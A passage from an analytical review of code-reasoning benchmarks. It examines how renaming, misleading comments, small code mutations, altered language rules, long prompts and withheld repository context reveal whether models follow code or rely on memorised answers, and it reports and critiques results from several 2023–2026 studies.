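This comparison includes only programs with many possible paths through the code, which left 37 questions from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench. Each question was run five times. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

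| Model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alikes | Unrelated | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ClassEval** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| **LiveCodeBench** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
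| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Nearly every score fell, but the ClassEval results are noisy. Each question on ClassEval is worth 2.7 points, so most of the changes amount to two questions or fewer. The clear exception is DeepSeek V3, whose score fell almost 21 points when the code used look-alike names.

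Models seem more likely to have lost track of which variable was which than to have used the meaning of names as a guide to the output. If they had relied on meaning, misleading names should have done the most damage. On LiveCodeBench they did the least, lowering scores by an average of 3 points, while look-alike names lowered them by 14. Look-alikes were also the worst on ClassEval.

The main objection to renaming studies is that people would lose track of the renamed code too. Programmers choose descriptive names because they make code easier to follow, so a lower score after renaming may only mean that the model has lost some legitimate help, not that it had memorised anything.

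Another result from Le and colleagues partly supports this objection. They asked models to summarise the programs and used GPT-4o to grade the summaries. GPT-4o's score for summarising whole ClassEval programs fell from 87 to 59 after renaming. It recognised one program as Minesweeper under the original names, but could only describe it line by line under the new ones. On LiveCodeBench, its score fell only from 73 to 70. It apparently still understood what those programs were for, so it probably made its extra output prediction mistakes while working through the steps.

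To look for memorised answers more directly, the researchers kept the programs but chose new inputs whose correct outputs differed from the published ones. They then counted how often a model still gave the published output. With the original names, GPT-4o did this 13 times on LiveCodeBench and Llama 4 Maverick did it nine times. Look-alike names reduced both counts to five, and misleading names reduced them to two for GPT-4o and three for Llama 4 Maverick.

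Confusion alone can't easily explain this, because a confused model should make more mistakes of every kind. The names seem to have helped the models retrieve old answers. But misleading names removed most of GPT-4o's old answers and lowered its accuracy on the published inputs by less than one point, so memorised answers probably added little to its score.

A useful control would replace good names with other good names, such as `total` with `running_sum`. The new names would still help a reader, but they would no longer match a memorised copy of the program. If accuracy fell as far as it does with placeholders, the loss of helpful names would be a poor explanation for the drop.

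### Misleading comments and irrelevant code

In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of changes on all 800 CRUXEval functions and 479 LiveCodeBench questions. They first removed existing comments and standardised the layout. Some of the changes added irrelevant code, such as branches that never run and functions that nothing calls. The table shows the average change in output prediction accuracy, in percentage points, for 17 models that answered directly.

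| Change | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Generic names | −2.4 | −8.2 |
| Conditions rewritten in a roundabout way | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| Irrelevant code | −8.0 | −3.9 |
| All of the above together | −13.2 | −15.5 |
| False comments | −12.0 | −16.0 |
| False messages in `print` statements | −12.3 | −15.0 |
| False hints about the answer | −7.1 | −17.8 |

Renaming has little effect on CRUXEval, where every function is already called `f`. Štorek and colleagues also used three of the 17 models in their deletion test, and renaming changed those three models' CRUXEval scores by at most 2.5 points. If those models were using shortcuts on CRUXEval, the shortcuts didn't depend much on names.

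The drop from adding irrelevant code is harder to interpret. *TREAT* (2025), an evaluation framework that reuses these tests, describes the combined changes to names, conditions and irrelevant code as exposing "whether LLMs rely on pattern matching". These changes may expose that, but they also make the program longer and harder to read, which would slow down a careful reader too.

A model that follows a false comment isn't reciting from training either. The comment is in the prompt, and comments in real code are usually true, but the model wrongly relies on it over the code. Instructing the model to ignore comments only partly corrects this. False comments lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 68% to 40%, and the instruction raised it only to 42%. When the model wrote out its steps, the instruction helped more, raising accuracy from 70% to 82%, still below the 92% it scored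 without false comments.

Messy code lowered the scores of reasoning models much less. The combined changes to names, conditions and irrelevant code lowered the scores of o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B by less than two points each. With false hints, o3-mini at its high reasoning setting lost 13 points on CRUXEval and 28 on LiveCodeBench, while the other two lost little. But QwQ-32B got stuck on a few questions. On one, it worked out the right answer, reconsidered it because of the hint, and then wrote "Hmm" more than 12,000 times.

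False comments slightly raised the average input-prediction score of models that answered directly. Lam and colleagues explain that many inputs can be correct, so a comment that leads a model to skip part of the code may also lead it to a simple answer that happens to work. When many answers are accepted, a steady score after a change to the code is therefore weak evidence that the model read it carefully.

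### Programs with one small change

Changing what the code does tests recitation more directly, because the old answer is now wrong. *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* borrows its method from mutation testing. The researchers tried every possible single change of certain kinds, such as replacing `+` with `-`, `<` with `<=`, `and` with `or`, `continue` with `break`, or one number with another.

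Of the changed programs that ran and gave a new output, they picked the one whose set of executed lines was most similar to the original's. This stops a change from making the question trivial, for example by making the function return on its second line. It controls difficulty only roughly, because a loop can run the same lines many more times.

The researchers applied this to 112 common list functions, such as sorting and searching, with three inputs each. The non-reasoning models wrote out their steps. The last column of the table gives the reversion rate.

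| Model | Correct on original | Correct on changed | Gave the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 91.7% | 37.3% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99.6% | 73.4% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 80.1% | 16.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 100% | 95.7% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 98.2% | 0.6% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

Most of the struggling models' errors were the original program's answer. Simply misreading one symbol, such as `<=` as `<`, doesn't explain this pattern, because misreading should cause errors in both directions. DeepSeek-Coder 33B's mistakes were almost entirely towards the familiar version. When it saw the original program, it gave the changed program's answer only 2.3% of the time.

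The bias disappeared on randomly generated functions, where DeepSeek-Coder 33B made both mistakes at about the same low rate. The model had no familiar version of these functions to revert to.

Qwen2.5-Coder 32B is the most useful model for comparison because Štorek and colleagues tested it too. It gave the old answer to 26% of the changed common functions but to fewer than 1% of the changed random ones. CRUXEval's functions are neither textbook algorithms nor random code, so the model's rate on them could be anywhere between the two, or higher when it has to answer without writing out its steps.

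New problems don't fully remove the bias. On programming-contest problems published after its training data ended, GPT-4o scored 89% on the original solutions and 80% on the changed ones. It gave the original program's answer for 8.6% of the changed programs, and the changed program's answer for 3.7% of the originals. The researchers suggest that new problems still contain common coding patterns.

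In another experiment, models saw both versions of a program and chose the one they were more confident about, without being told that one was a changed copy. For the common functions, o3-mini picked the original 97% of the time, yet it answered correctly whichever version it chose. A model can therefore recognise familiar code and still read unfamiliar code properly.

### Giving familiar code new rules

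Researchers can also leave a program as it is and change the rules of the language. This approach goes back to *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ThonPy, an invented version of Python that counts positions in a list or string from 1 instead of 0. The expression `"qrstu"[4]` gives "u" in Python but "t" in ThonPy.

Wu and colleagues took short programs from HumanEval and kept the 113 test cases whose outputs differed between the two languages. They removed the descriptions of what the functions do, because they would have been wrong under the new rule. They also asked simple questions like the one about "qrstu" to separate models that hadn't understood the rule from models that couldn't apply it to a whole program. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude all did worse in ThonPy.

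Most programmers would probably make mistakes in ThonPy too. The researchers accept that people might do worse under time pressure, but expect that they could adapt if they had time to check their work. Across most of the tasks, models that did well under normal rules also tended to do well under altered ones, so the researchers see reasoning and reciting as two ends of a scale.

Later researchers changed far more than the numbering. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave models programs in a small language similar to C, along with its formal rules, and asked for the final values of the variables. In one version of the rules, familiar operators swap meanings, so that `+` subtracts and `<` means "greater than". In another, rare symbols from an ancient script replace the operators and keywords. These are some of the results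 on 162 programs written by people:

| Model | Normal rules | Swapped operators | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, with chain of thought | 75% | 3% | 56% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 71% | 82% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |

Most models did much worse with swapped operators than with new symbols. This suggests that the operators' usual meanings interfered, because new symbols should be at least as hard if unfamiliar rules were the only problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well with both on these programs, but on very long machine-generated ones its score fell from 69% to 26% when the operators were swapped.

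Scores also depend on how the rules are written. The table uses a notation called K. When Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the same swapped rules in a more detailed notation, QwQ 32B's score fell from 71% to 7%. Most models could read the notation, since they matched individual rules to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly, but applying dozens of rules in sequence takes a different skill.

A later study, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, uses the same language but has models predict only whether a program runs or which rule it breaks. On human-written programs, the median drop in accuracy was 19 points with swapped operators and 32 with new symbols. In the earlier study, accuracy fell more with swapped operators. The design of the questions probably explains some of the difference.

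One sixth of the programs are valid, and the rest are split equally among five errors: dividing by zero, taking a remainder modulo zero, using an undeclared variable, and using `break` or `continue` outside a loop. Swapping the operators directly affects only division by zero. If `*` now means division, a model that reads it as multiplication would miss the error in `3045 * 0`. The remainder operator and the keywords keep their normal meanings.

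A model that ignored the swapped meanings could therefore score about 83% if it got everything else right. No model scored above 81%, so even the highest scores don't show that any model used the new meanings.

New symbols also replace `break` and `continue`, so they make more of the questions unfamiliar. The strongest model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, scored 99% in K notation under normal rules, 98% with new symbols and 77% with swapped operators. It could follow new rules when the symbols had no familiar meaning to override.

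### What deletion and alteration can each establish

The letter counter shows the main advantage of altering code. If `count = 0` is missing, a model could answer 18 either from memory or by sensibly restoring the line. If the line reads `count = 5`, there is nothing to restore, so a model that follows the code answers 23, while a model that answers from memory still gives 18.

The original program's answer is therefore much stronger evidence of recitation when code has been changed than when it has been deleted. It still isn't conclusive, because a model might treat an odd-looking line as a typo and correct it without saying so. The model would then have failed to follow the code, but its answer wouldn't be memorised.

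A correct new answer shows that the changed line probably affected the model's response, but not that the model traced the whole program. For example, changing the comparison in bubble sort from `>` to `<` makes the function sort from largest to smallest. A model could recognise that the flipped sign reverses the sort and write down the list without following any swaps.

Deleting code is better than changing it at revealing questions a model can answer by guessing. A model that could guess "Vipra" in the earlier prefix example might also trace an altered version of the function perfectly, so only a test that removes the code would reveal that the original question is easy to guess.

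Deletion also works on any line. The mutation study's edits could change only operators, numbers and a few keywords, so they could not alter `s = s.lower()`. A tester can delete that line, although doing so may be harmless.

Štorek and colleagues describe deletion as "complementary" to changing a program's results, and a tester could use both on the same function. The tester would first change `count = 0` to `count = 5` and check that the model answers 23, then delete the line. A model that repairs the function will almost certainly start the count at 0 and answer 18, and a model that remembers the published answer will also give 18. Either would reach 23 only by luck, so the drop in correct answers no longer depends on how well the model guesses the missing line.

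## How shortcuts can mask failures in long prompts

In almost every test so far, the model saw one short function and little else. A coding assistant usually has to find the relevant function among thousands of lines of code, and many models use code less reliably as the prompt grows. Štorek and colleagues ran their deletion test because they suspected that CRUXEval understates this problem. A model that loses track of a function in a long prompt may still reach the answer by a shortcut, and much of the loss then doesn't show up in its score.

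### How a shortcut flattens a drop

As before, a model's score is *u* + (1 − *u*) × *g*, where *u* is the share of questions it answers by following the code and *g* is the success rate of shortcuts on the rest. Suppose that putting the questions into a long prompt cuts *u* from 80% to 20%, a relative drop of 75%. The drop in the score depends on how often shortcuts work:

| Success rate of shortcuts | Score in a short prompt | Score in a long prompt | Relative drop in score |
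|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 20% | 75% |
| 20% | 84% | 36% | 57% |
| 40% | 88% | 52% | 41% |
| 60% | 92% | 68% | 26% |

Suppose a model fails to follow the code on 20% of questions in a short prompt and 80% in a long one. If shortcuts still give the right answer on 40% of those failures, its score falls only from 88% to 52%. Even if the model never followed the code, it would score 40%.

A tester who knows *g* can correct for the masking by solving the formula for *u*, which gives *u* = (score − *g*) / (1 − *g*). For a score of 52% and a *g* of 40%, this gives the correct *u* of 20%.

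Shortcuts can mask failures this way only if they still work in a long prompt. Guessing from the input should still work, because the input is in the question, not in the surrounding code. Recognising quicksort is less likely to work, since the model has to notice the familiar lines among everything else. If the long prompt halved the success rate of shortcuts from 40% to 20%, the score would fall to 36%, a drop of 59%, so the shortcuts would mask less of the failure.

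A model can answer from memory even when the prompt is very long. *LCM* (2026), a paper on managing long inputs, describes a test case with 131,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). The task was to count the questions in a long list that belonged to a certain category. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the list as a public dataset and reported that all 3,182 questions matched the published labels, which gave it the exact count. The researchers left tasks like this out of their scores.

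### SemTrace, a task where every line counts

To measure the loss without masking, Štorek and colleagues designed SemTrace, an output prediction task with functions like this one:

```python
def f(x):
    arr = [0, 0, 0, 0]
    arr[2] = x + 17
    arr[0] = x - 52
    arr[3] = x - 8
    arr[1] = x + 61
    return arr
```

For the input 34, the function returns [-18, 95, 51, 26].

Each function creates a list of zeros and fills it with 4 to 10 assignments in random order. Every assignment adds a random whole number from −100 to 99 to the input and stores the result in its own place in the list. A model that misses a line therefore has a 1 in 200 chance of guessing its number. The chance of guessing all four numbers in a function like the one above is about 1 in 1.6 billion.

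The assignments also don't depend on each other, so an early mistake doesn't make later values wrong, as it can in an ordinary function. A tester can compare the model's list with the correct one and see which lines the model got right.

Štorek and colleagues report no deletion curve for SemTrace. They argue from its design that a model must use the code to succeed, and a short calculation supports them. A function with four assignments has six lines that can be deleted, which gives 63 incomplete versions. Only three of these keep all four assignments, and a model could repair them by restoring the first line, the last line or both. The other 60 are each missing at least one number that the model would have to guess. If the model solves the intact function, its semantic recall sensitivity is therefore about 0.95 or higher.

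The formula would still give SemTrace a low score for a model that fails most of the intact questions. Gemma 3 27B solves 12.25% of them, so its average sensitivity could be at most 0.12, even if it never used a shortcut.

### Copying a function and predicting its output

For the long-prompt experiment, Štorek and colleagues hid each target function among 20, 40, 60 or 80 unrelated functions of about 200 tokens each, making prompts of roughly 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. They moved the target through 11 evenly spaced positions and put the question both before and after the code.

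They compared output prediction with lexical recall, which means reproducing code from the prompt word for word. To test recall, they put a unique six-character key in front of every line, gave the model the keys of a CRUXEval function's first and last lines, and asked for the whole function. The six larger models got more than 95% of these right wherever the function was in the prompt, with a median relative drop of 2.39%. Some smaller models were less consistent, such as DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite, which did worse when the function was in the middle or at the beginning.

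Position mattered much more when the models had to predict an output. On CRUXEval, accuracy was lowest when the target was 60% to 80% of the way through the code, and the larger models lost between 16% and 84% of their best score. The decline was already visible with 20 extra functions. These are the median relative drops:

| Language | Models | CRUXEval output prediction | SemTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
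| Python | Six larger models | 53.36% | 92.73% |
| JavaScript | Four models | 34.72% | 80.39% |
| PHP | The same four | 14.35% | 76.12% |

The researchers measured each drop from the model's score at its best position in a prompt of the same length, so the drops exclude any loss that affects every position. With 80 extra functions, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B lost 53 points on SemTrace, a relative drop of 91.38%, which implies a fall from about 58% to 5%. But the model scored 85% when it saw the function alone, so the long prompt lowered its score by about 27 points even at its best position.

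The results in other languages are weaker evidence than the Python results. Štorek and colleagues chose JavaScript and PHP because earlier work found that models' results in these languages were among the least correlated with their results in Python. This makes the check demanding, but three of the four models they used (Llama 3.1 8B, Codestral 22B and Gemma 3 27B) score below 25% on SemTrace even in Python with no extra code. It's also unclear how the PHP median treats the models that scored zero from the start.

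Štorek and colleagues conclude that models can find the code in a long prompt but fail to use it. The copying test only partly supports this, because copying a function is easier than looking up its lines one by one. Once a model has found the first line, each next line comes right after the one it has just written. In SemTrace, the assignments are shuffled but the answer must list the values in order, so the model has to find a different line for each value.

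In the May 2025 version of their paper, Štorek and colleagues tested this kind of lookup by giving the model a key and asking for the one line it identified. Most models that could copy whole functions did poorly on this test. The researchers suggested that models may be able to retrieve some lines only with the help of the lines before them. In the 2026 version, they leave this test out and say that retrieval failures can't explain the drop in output prediction.

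A better control for SemTrace would have the model list the numbers without doing the arithmetic. For the function above, the correct answer would be [-52, 61, 17, -8]. If accuracy on this task fell as steeply as it does on SemTrace for code in the middle of the prompt, the models would be having trouble finding the lines. If accuracy stayed level, they would be having trouble using the lines they found.

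### Whether shortcuts explain the gap

Štorek and colleagues attribute the difference between the two drops to shortcuts that raise scores on CRUXEval but not on SemTrace. They reject unfamiliarity with SemTrace as the explanation, because four of the six larger models scored much better on it than on CRUXEval when the prompt contained only the function.

Shortcuts could plausibly be common enough to have this effect. Without extra code, the six models' median score on CRUXEval output prediction was about 55%. If their use of the code on CRUXEval fell by 92.73%, as their SemTrace scores did, shortcuts would have to work on about 24% of the remaining questions to limit the drop in the score to 53.36%. In the deletion test, the ten models still gave the original output roughly 18% of the time with half of the lines gone, which is in the same range.

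But the two tasks also differ in how much a small mistake costs. SemTrace uses exact match, so one wrong number spoils the whole list. If a model gets each line right with probability *p* and its mistakes are independent, it gets all *k* lines right with probability *p*ᵏ:

| Assignments | 98% right per line | 90% right per line | 80% right per line | 70% right per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 66% | 41% | 24% |
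| 7 | 87% | 48% | 21% | 8% |
| 10 | 82% | 35% | 11% | 3% |

When accuracy per line falls from 98% to 70%, the model still gets most lines right, but its score on seven-line functions falls from 87% to 8%. A relative drop of 29% in accuracy per line therefore produces a relative drop of 91% in the score, almost as large as the reported median. This could happen even if CRUXEval allowed no shortcuts.

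Exact match affects longer programs even more. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) gives the example of a model that simulates each step correctly 98% of the time. Such a model would get through 50 steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

CRUXEval also uses exact match, but about a quarter of single-line deletions from its functions leave the answer unchanged, whereas deleting a SemTrace assignment almost always changes it.

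Štorek and colleagues also counted how many places in the list each model got right. These partial-match curves dip in the same region as the exact-match curves but are smoother, which they take as a sign that models use some lines and miss others. So the models seem to use less of the code when it's in the middle of a long prompt, but the 92.73% figure exaggerates the drop. The paper shows the curves but doesn't give a median drop, so there is no partial-match figure to compare with the 53.36% on CRUXEval.

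The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, so it is only a rough guide. If mistakes cluster, for example because a model sometimes overlooks the entire function, exact match falls less for the same drop in per-line accuracy.

Two of the six models also scored low on SemTrace before any extra code was added. The last column of this table gives their estimated accuracy per line, calculated from the exact-match score by assuming independent mistakes and an even mix of function lengths.

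| Model | SemTrace score without extra code | Estimated accuracy per line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek Coder V2 | 96.0% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.1% | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 85.3% | 98% |
| Codestral 22B | 23.3% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.3% | 72% |

The researchers chose two-digit arithmetic so that it wouldn't be an obstacle, but it apparently was one for Codestral and Gemma. Both models' scores fell to zero in the middle of long prompts, which counts as a 100% drop however low the starting score. Leaving them out could only lower the median drop or keep it the same. The effect also appears in a stronger model, Qwen, whose score fell from 85% to nearly zero.

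Some answers also contained unevaluated expressions such as `81 - 43`. Štorek and colleagues accepted these because Python evaluates the expression to 38. Models from the Gemma and Llama families wrote them much more often when the function was near the middle of the prompt. In those cases the model had found the right line and number but had not done the arithmetic, so some answers counted as semantic recall show only lexical recall.

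A tester could separate the effect of shortcuts from that of exact match by adding a predictable version of SemTrace, in which the assignments add 1, 2, 3 and so on in order. It would have as many lines to get right, but a model could use the pattern to fill in any it missed. If scores fell much less in long prompts on the predictable version than on the original, shortcuts would be the likely reason.

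Štorek and colleagues ran both the deletion test and the long-prompt test on the same CRUXEval functions, so their data could be used for another check. If shortcuts mask failures, accuracy should fall more steeply with position on functions that a model gets wrong once lines are missing than on those it still gets right. The researchers don't report this comparison.

### GPT-4.1 and larger numbers

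GPT-4.1 stayed near 100% on SemTrace at every position and prompt length, although its CRUXEval score did depend on position. Štorek and colleagues suspected that the model had memorised the results of two-digit addition and subtraction. If so, it would only need to find the two numbers and retrieve the memorised answer, which is closer to lexical recall than to working out what the code does.

To test this, they gave GPT-4.1 versions of SemTrace with longer numbers, surrounded by 80 extra functions. With three-digit numbers, the model's accuracy was near-perfect wherever the function appeared in the prompt. With four digits, accuracy fell by up to 31 percentage points when the function was near the middle. The effect grew with five digits and again with six, where the model lost up to 43% of its best score. Even with only about 100 functions, a 31-point drop is too large to be chance.

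The researchers conclude that GPT-4.1 has the same weakness as the other models once memorised sums no longer help. But longer numbers also make each line harder, which alone could produce the same pattern. If GPT-4.1 scored 95% on seven-line functions with four-digit numbers at its best position and 64% at its worst, its per-line accuracy would fall from 99.3% to 93.8%. With two-digit numbers, the model may make too few mistakes for such a position effect to be visible.

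The three-digit result also fits poorly with memorisation. There are 8,100 possible pairs of two-digit numbers and 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers. A model could plausibly have memorised most of the two-digit pairs, but it is unlikely to have memorised most of the three-digit ones. The change at four digits may have more to do with how the model splits up numbers. OpenAI's models of this generation split numbers into pieces of up to three digits, so a four-digit number takes two pieces and the model has to carry between them.

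DeepSeek Coder V2's results also count against the memorisation account. It scored 96% on two-digit SemTrace without extra code, so it got about 99% of the individual sums right. If memorised sums kept GPT-4.1's accuracy from depending on position, they should have done the same for DeepSeek Coder V2. But according to the May 2025 version of the paper, its accuracy varied more with position than the other models' did. GPT-4.1 may simply be better at using long prompts.

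A tester could make the lines harder while keeping the numbers short, for instance with `x + 17 - 52 + 38`. The model could have memorised each small sum, but it would have to do several in a row. If position then started to matter for GPT-4.1, the difficulty of each line would explain the results better than a lack of memorised sums.

### Long code prompts in 2026

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025 and had to answer immediately. A reasoning model could first copy the function out of the long prompt and then work through its copy. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B can copy more than 95% of functions from any position and solves 85% of SemTrace functions when they are presented alone. If it copied each function before solving it, it should score around 81% anywhere in the prompt, compared with about 5% at its worst position when it answers directly. The 92.73% drop is therefore a poor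 predictor of how models that can write out their steps would perform.

The clearest evidence of masking in long code prompts comes from Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*. They asked questions about large Java and COBOL programs, once with four answer options and once without any. They also placed the piece of code needed for the answer at the start, middle or end of a long stretch of unrelated code. Since the questions stayed the same, this shows how much the options hide. These are the results for COBOL at 128,000 tokens:

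| Model | Format | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4 8B | With options | 53.3% | 64.0% | 81.3% |
| Granite 4 8B | Without options | 20.0% | 32.0% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | With options | 70.7% | 76.0% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Without options | 40.0% | 46.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | With options | 80.0% | 77.3% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | Without options | 69.3% | 65.3% | 70.7% |

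Moving the code from the end of the prompt to the start lowered Granite's score by 71% when it had to write its own answer, but by only 34% when it could choose from options. Llama's score fell by 33% and 16%, respectively. A model can pick the right option by luck or because the option's wording resembles something in the code, so the options act like shortcuts in the masking formula. Another language model graded the written answers and may have been too strict, but that should affect all code positions about equally.

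In this test, models generally did best when the relevant code was at the end and showed no special weakness when it was in the middle. In both formats, position barely affected Qwen3 30B Thinking, the only model in the position test trained as a "thinking" model. This suggests that written reasoning may help, but one model isn't enough to establish this.

Masking is harder to find in *RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *RepoReasoner* took unit tests from 14 real Python projects, hid the expected value, and asked models to predict it from code spread over several files. DeepSeek-R1 scored 69.1% when the prompt contained only the files the test used. Its score fell to 58.5% when a search tool selected 10,000 tokens of code from the project, and to 58.3% with 30,000 tokens. The search tool may have missed some of the necessary files, so the lower scores may not be due only to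 distracting code.

The researchers also rewrote the tests with new inputs and outputs to see whether models relied on memorised answers. This lowered the seven models' scores by an average of 5.4 points when they were given exactly the right files, but by only 1.2 points when they were given 10,000 tokens of retrieved code.

If memorised answers had been masking failures, the rewritten tests should have lowered scores more when files were missing, not less, because a model that can use less of the code should depend more on memory. Wang and colleagues read the lower scores on rewritten tests as a sign of memorisation, but their tool had instructions to make the new tests more complex. Harder inputs would lower scores most when a model had all the code it needed to work out the answer. The missing files may also have contained cues that would have helped the model recall a memorised answer.

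Models that reason before answering can still lose accuracy when the prompt is long. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put long passages of Shakespeare before maths and science problems. Models wrote much less reasoning than when given the same problem alone. On a set of science questions, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, cut its reasoning from about 10,800 tokens to 3,700, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 58%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview stayed at 90%. On 400 olympiad-level maths problems, all five models tested lost accuracy, by 2.5 to 9.8 points.

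Long prompts mainly shortened the reasoning after the model's first possible answer. In one comparison, the reasoning was 12% shorter up to that answer and 36% shorter after it. Models checked their answers less, and accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard problems. A benchmark full of easy questions could therefore fail to detect this change, even if none of them allowed a shortcut.

How well a model handles a long prompt also depends on what it has to do with the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes LongCodeU, a 2025 benchmark on which nine models did substantially worse beyond 32,000 tokens. They had the most trouble with relationships between different pieces of code.

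GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest recent model in these studies, handles far longer prompts on at least one task. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could work out the result of an eight-step program from 320 shuffled records of earlier computations, about 121,000 tokens in all. Each record contained a function, an example input and the output. Reading the prompt directly with high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol got the final result and all eight records right 94% of the time. If its mistakes were independent, it got each step right more than 99% of the time.

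The records make the task easier than tracing 320 functions because the model can search for a matching input and read off the stored output. The model still has to check what the functions do, since some give the same output on the example shown but differ on other inputs.

GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse when similar-looking code was misleading. In another task, it was given 200 Python programs, totaling about 100,000 tokens, and had to find every pair that does the same thing. Pham and colleagues surrounded the matching programs with slightly changed copies that behave differently, so a matching pair could look less alike than a wrong one. The model found all five matching pairs, with no wrong ones, 44% of the time, or 52% with tools for searching the collection.

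Exact match makes this result look worse too. If the model's mistakes on different pairs were independent, a score of 44% would mean it got each pair right about 85% of the time. Pham and colleagues didn't give the model the same programs in smaller groups, so it's unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the length of the prompt and how much from telling similar programs apart.

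## Withholding code in repository and security benchmarks

Many coding benchmarks involve more than predicting the output of a short function. A model may have to fix a bug in a project with hundreds of files, or decide whether a function from a large program is safe. Testers can also check whether the model needs the code in these tasks by withholding the whole project or the code surrounding the function.

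### Finding the faulty file without the project

SWE-bench Verified, the best-known benchmark built from whole projects, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, including Django and scikit-learn. Each task gives the model an issue (a written report of a bug or missing feature) and the project's code from just before developers resolved the issue. The model has to change the code, and hidden tests check the result.

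The first step in fixing an issue is to find the file that needs changing. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, asked ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic to do this given only the project's name and the issue text. The projects have 764 Python files on average, so blind guessing would almost never work. The models named a correct file 60% to 76% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 did best.

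This doesn't show that the models remembered the benchmark, because the issue may name the file, as 27% of issues in SWE-bench Verified do. Some issues also contain the fix. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 patches that a GPT-4 agent wrote for SWE-bench, in which the issue included the complete solution about a third of the time.

The model's training data may also have covered the project. Anyone who works on scikit-learn could guess that a bug in ridge regression is in `sklearn/linear_model/ridge.py`. This knowledge is useful in real work, and using it isn't cheating.

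So the result needs a comparison with issues from outside the benchmark. On other popular projects, the best model reached 53%, or 56% in a later version of the study with more issues. Liang and colleagues also collected newer issues from the benchmark's own projects, and they rescored everything without the issues that mention a file path or an import. These are o3's results from the later version:

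| Source of the issues | All issues | No path in the text |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| The rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 63% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Other popular projects | 55% | 47% |

File names in the text explain little of the gap, which stays about as large without them. Familiarity with the projects doesn't seem to explain much either. In the last column, o3's score on newer issues from the familiar projects was only 3 points higher than on issues from other projects, but 20 points lower than on SWE-bench Verified.

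Memory of the specific issues would explain this, though the sets differ in other ways. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified by having engineers filter out unclear tasks, so its issues should be easier to locate. Newer issues may also concern files that developers added or moved after the model's training.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a similar test on two Claude models, with and without a list of the project's file names. They compared SWE-bench Verified with BeetleBox, from which they took 500 issues in five other popular Python projects, and with SWE-rebench, which keeps adding new issues. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

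| Benchmark | All edited files, issue only | All edited files, with file list | At least one, issue only | At least one, with file list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65% | 76% | 73% | 84% |
| BeetleBox | 12% | 21% | 43% | 69% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17% | 43% | 35% | 87% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12% | 28% | 34% | 74% |

The abstract reports performance three times better on SWE-bench Verified, and six times better at finding the edited files without any project context. The second figure is relative to BeetleBox, and in the table it is closer to five.

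Even five times is probably too high, because an answer counts as correct only if it includes every edited file, which is harder when a fix touches several. On BeetleBox, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found at least one of the edited files 43% of the time but all of them only 12% of the time, which suggests that many of the benchmark's fixes touch several files. If one file is enough, the advantage over BeetleBox shrinks to 1.7 times. This looser measure understates the advantage, because a fix that touches more files gives the model more chances to find one.

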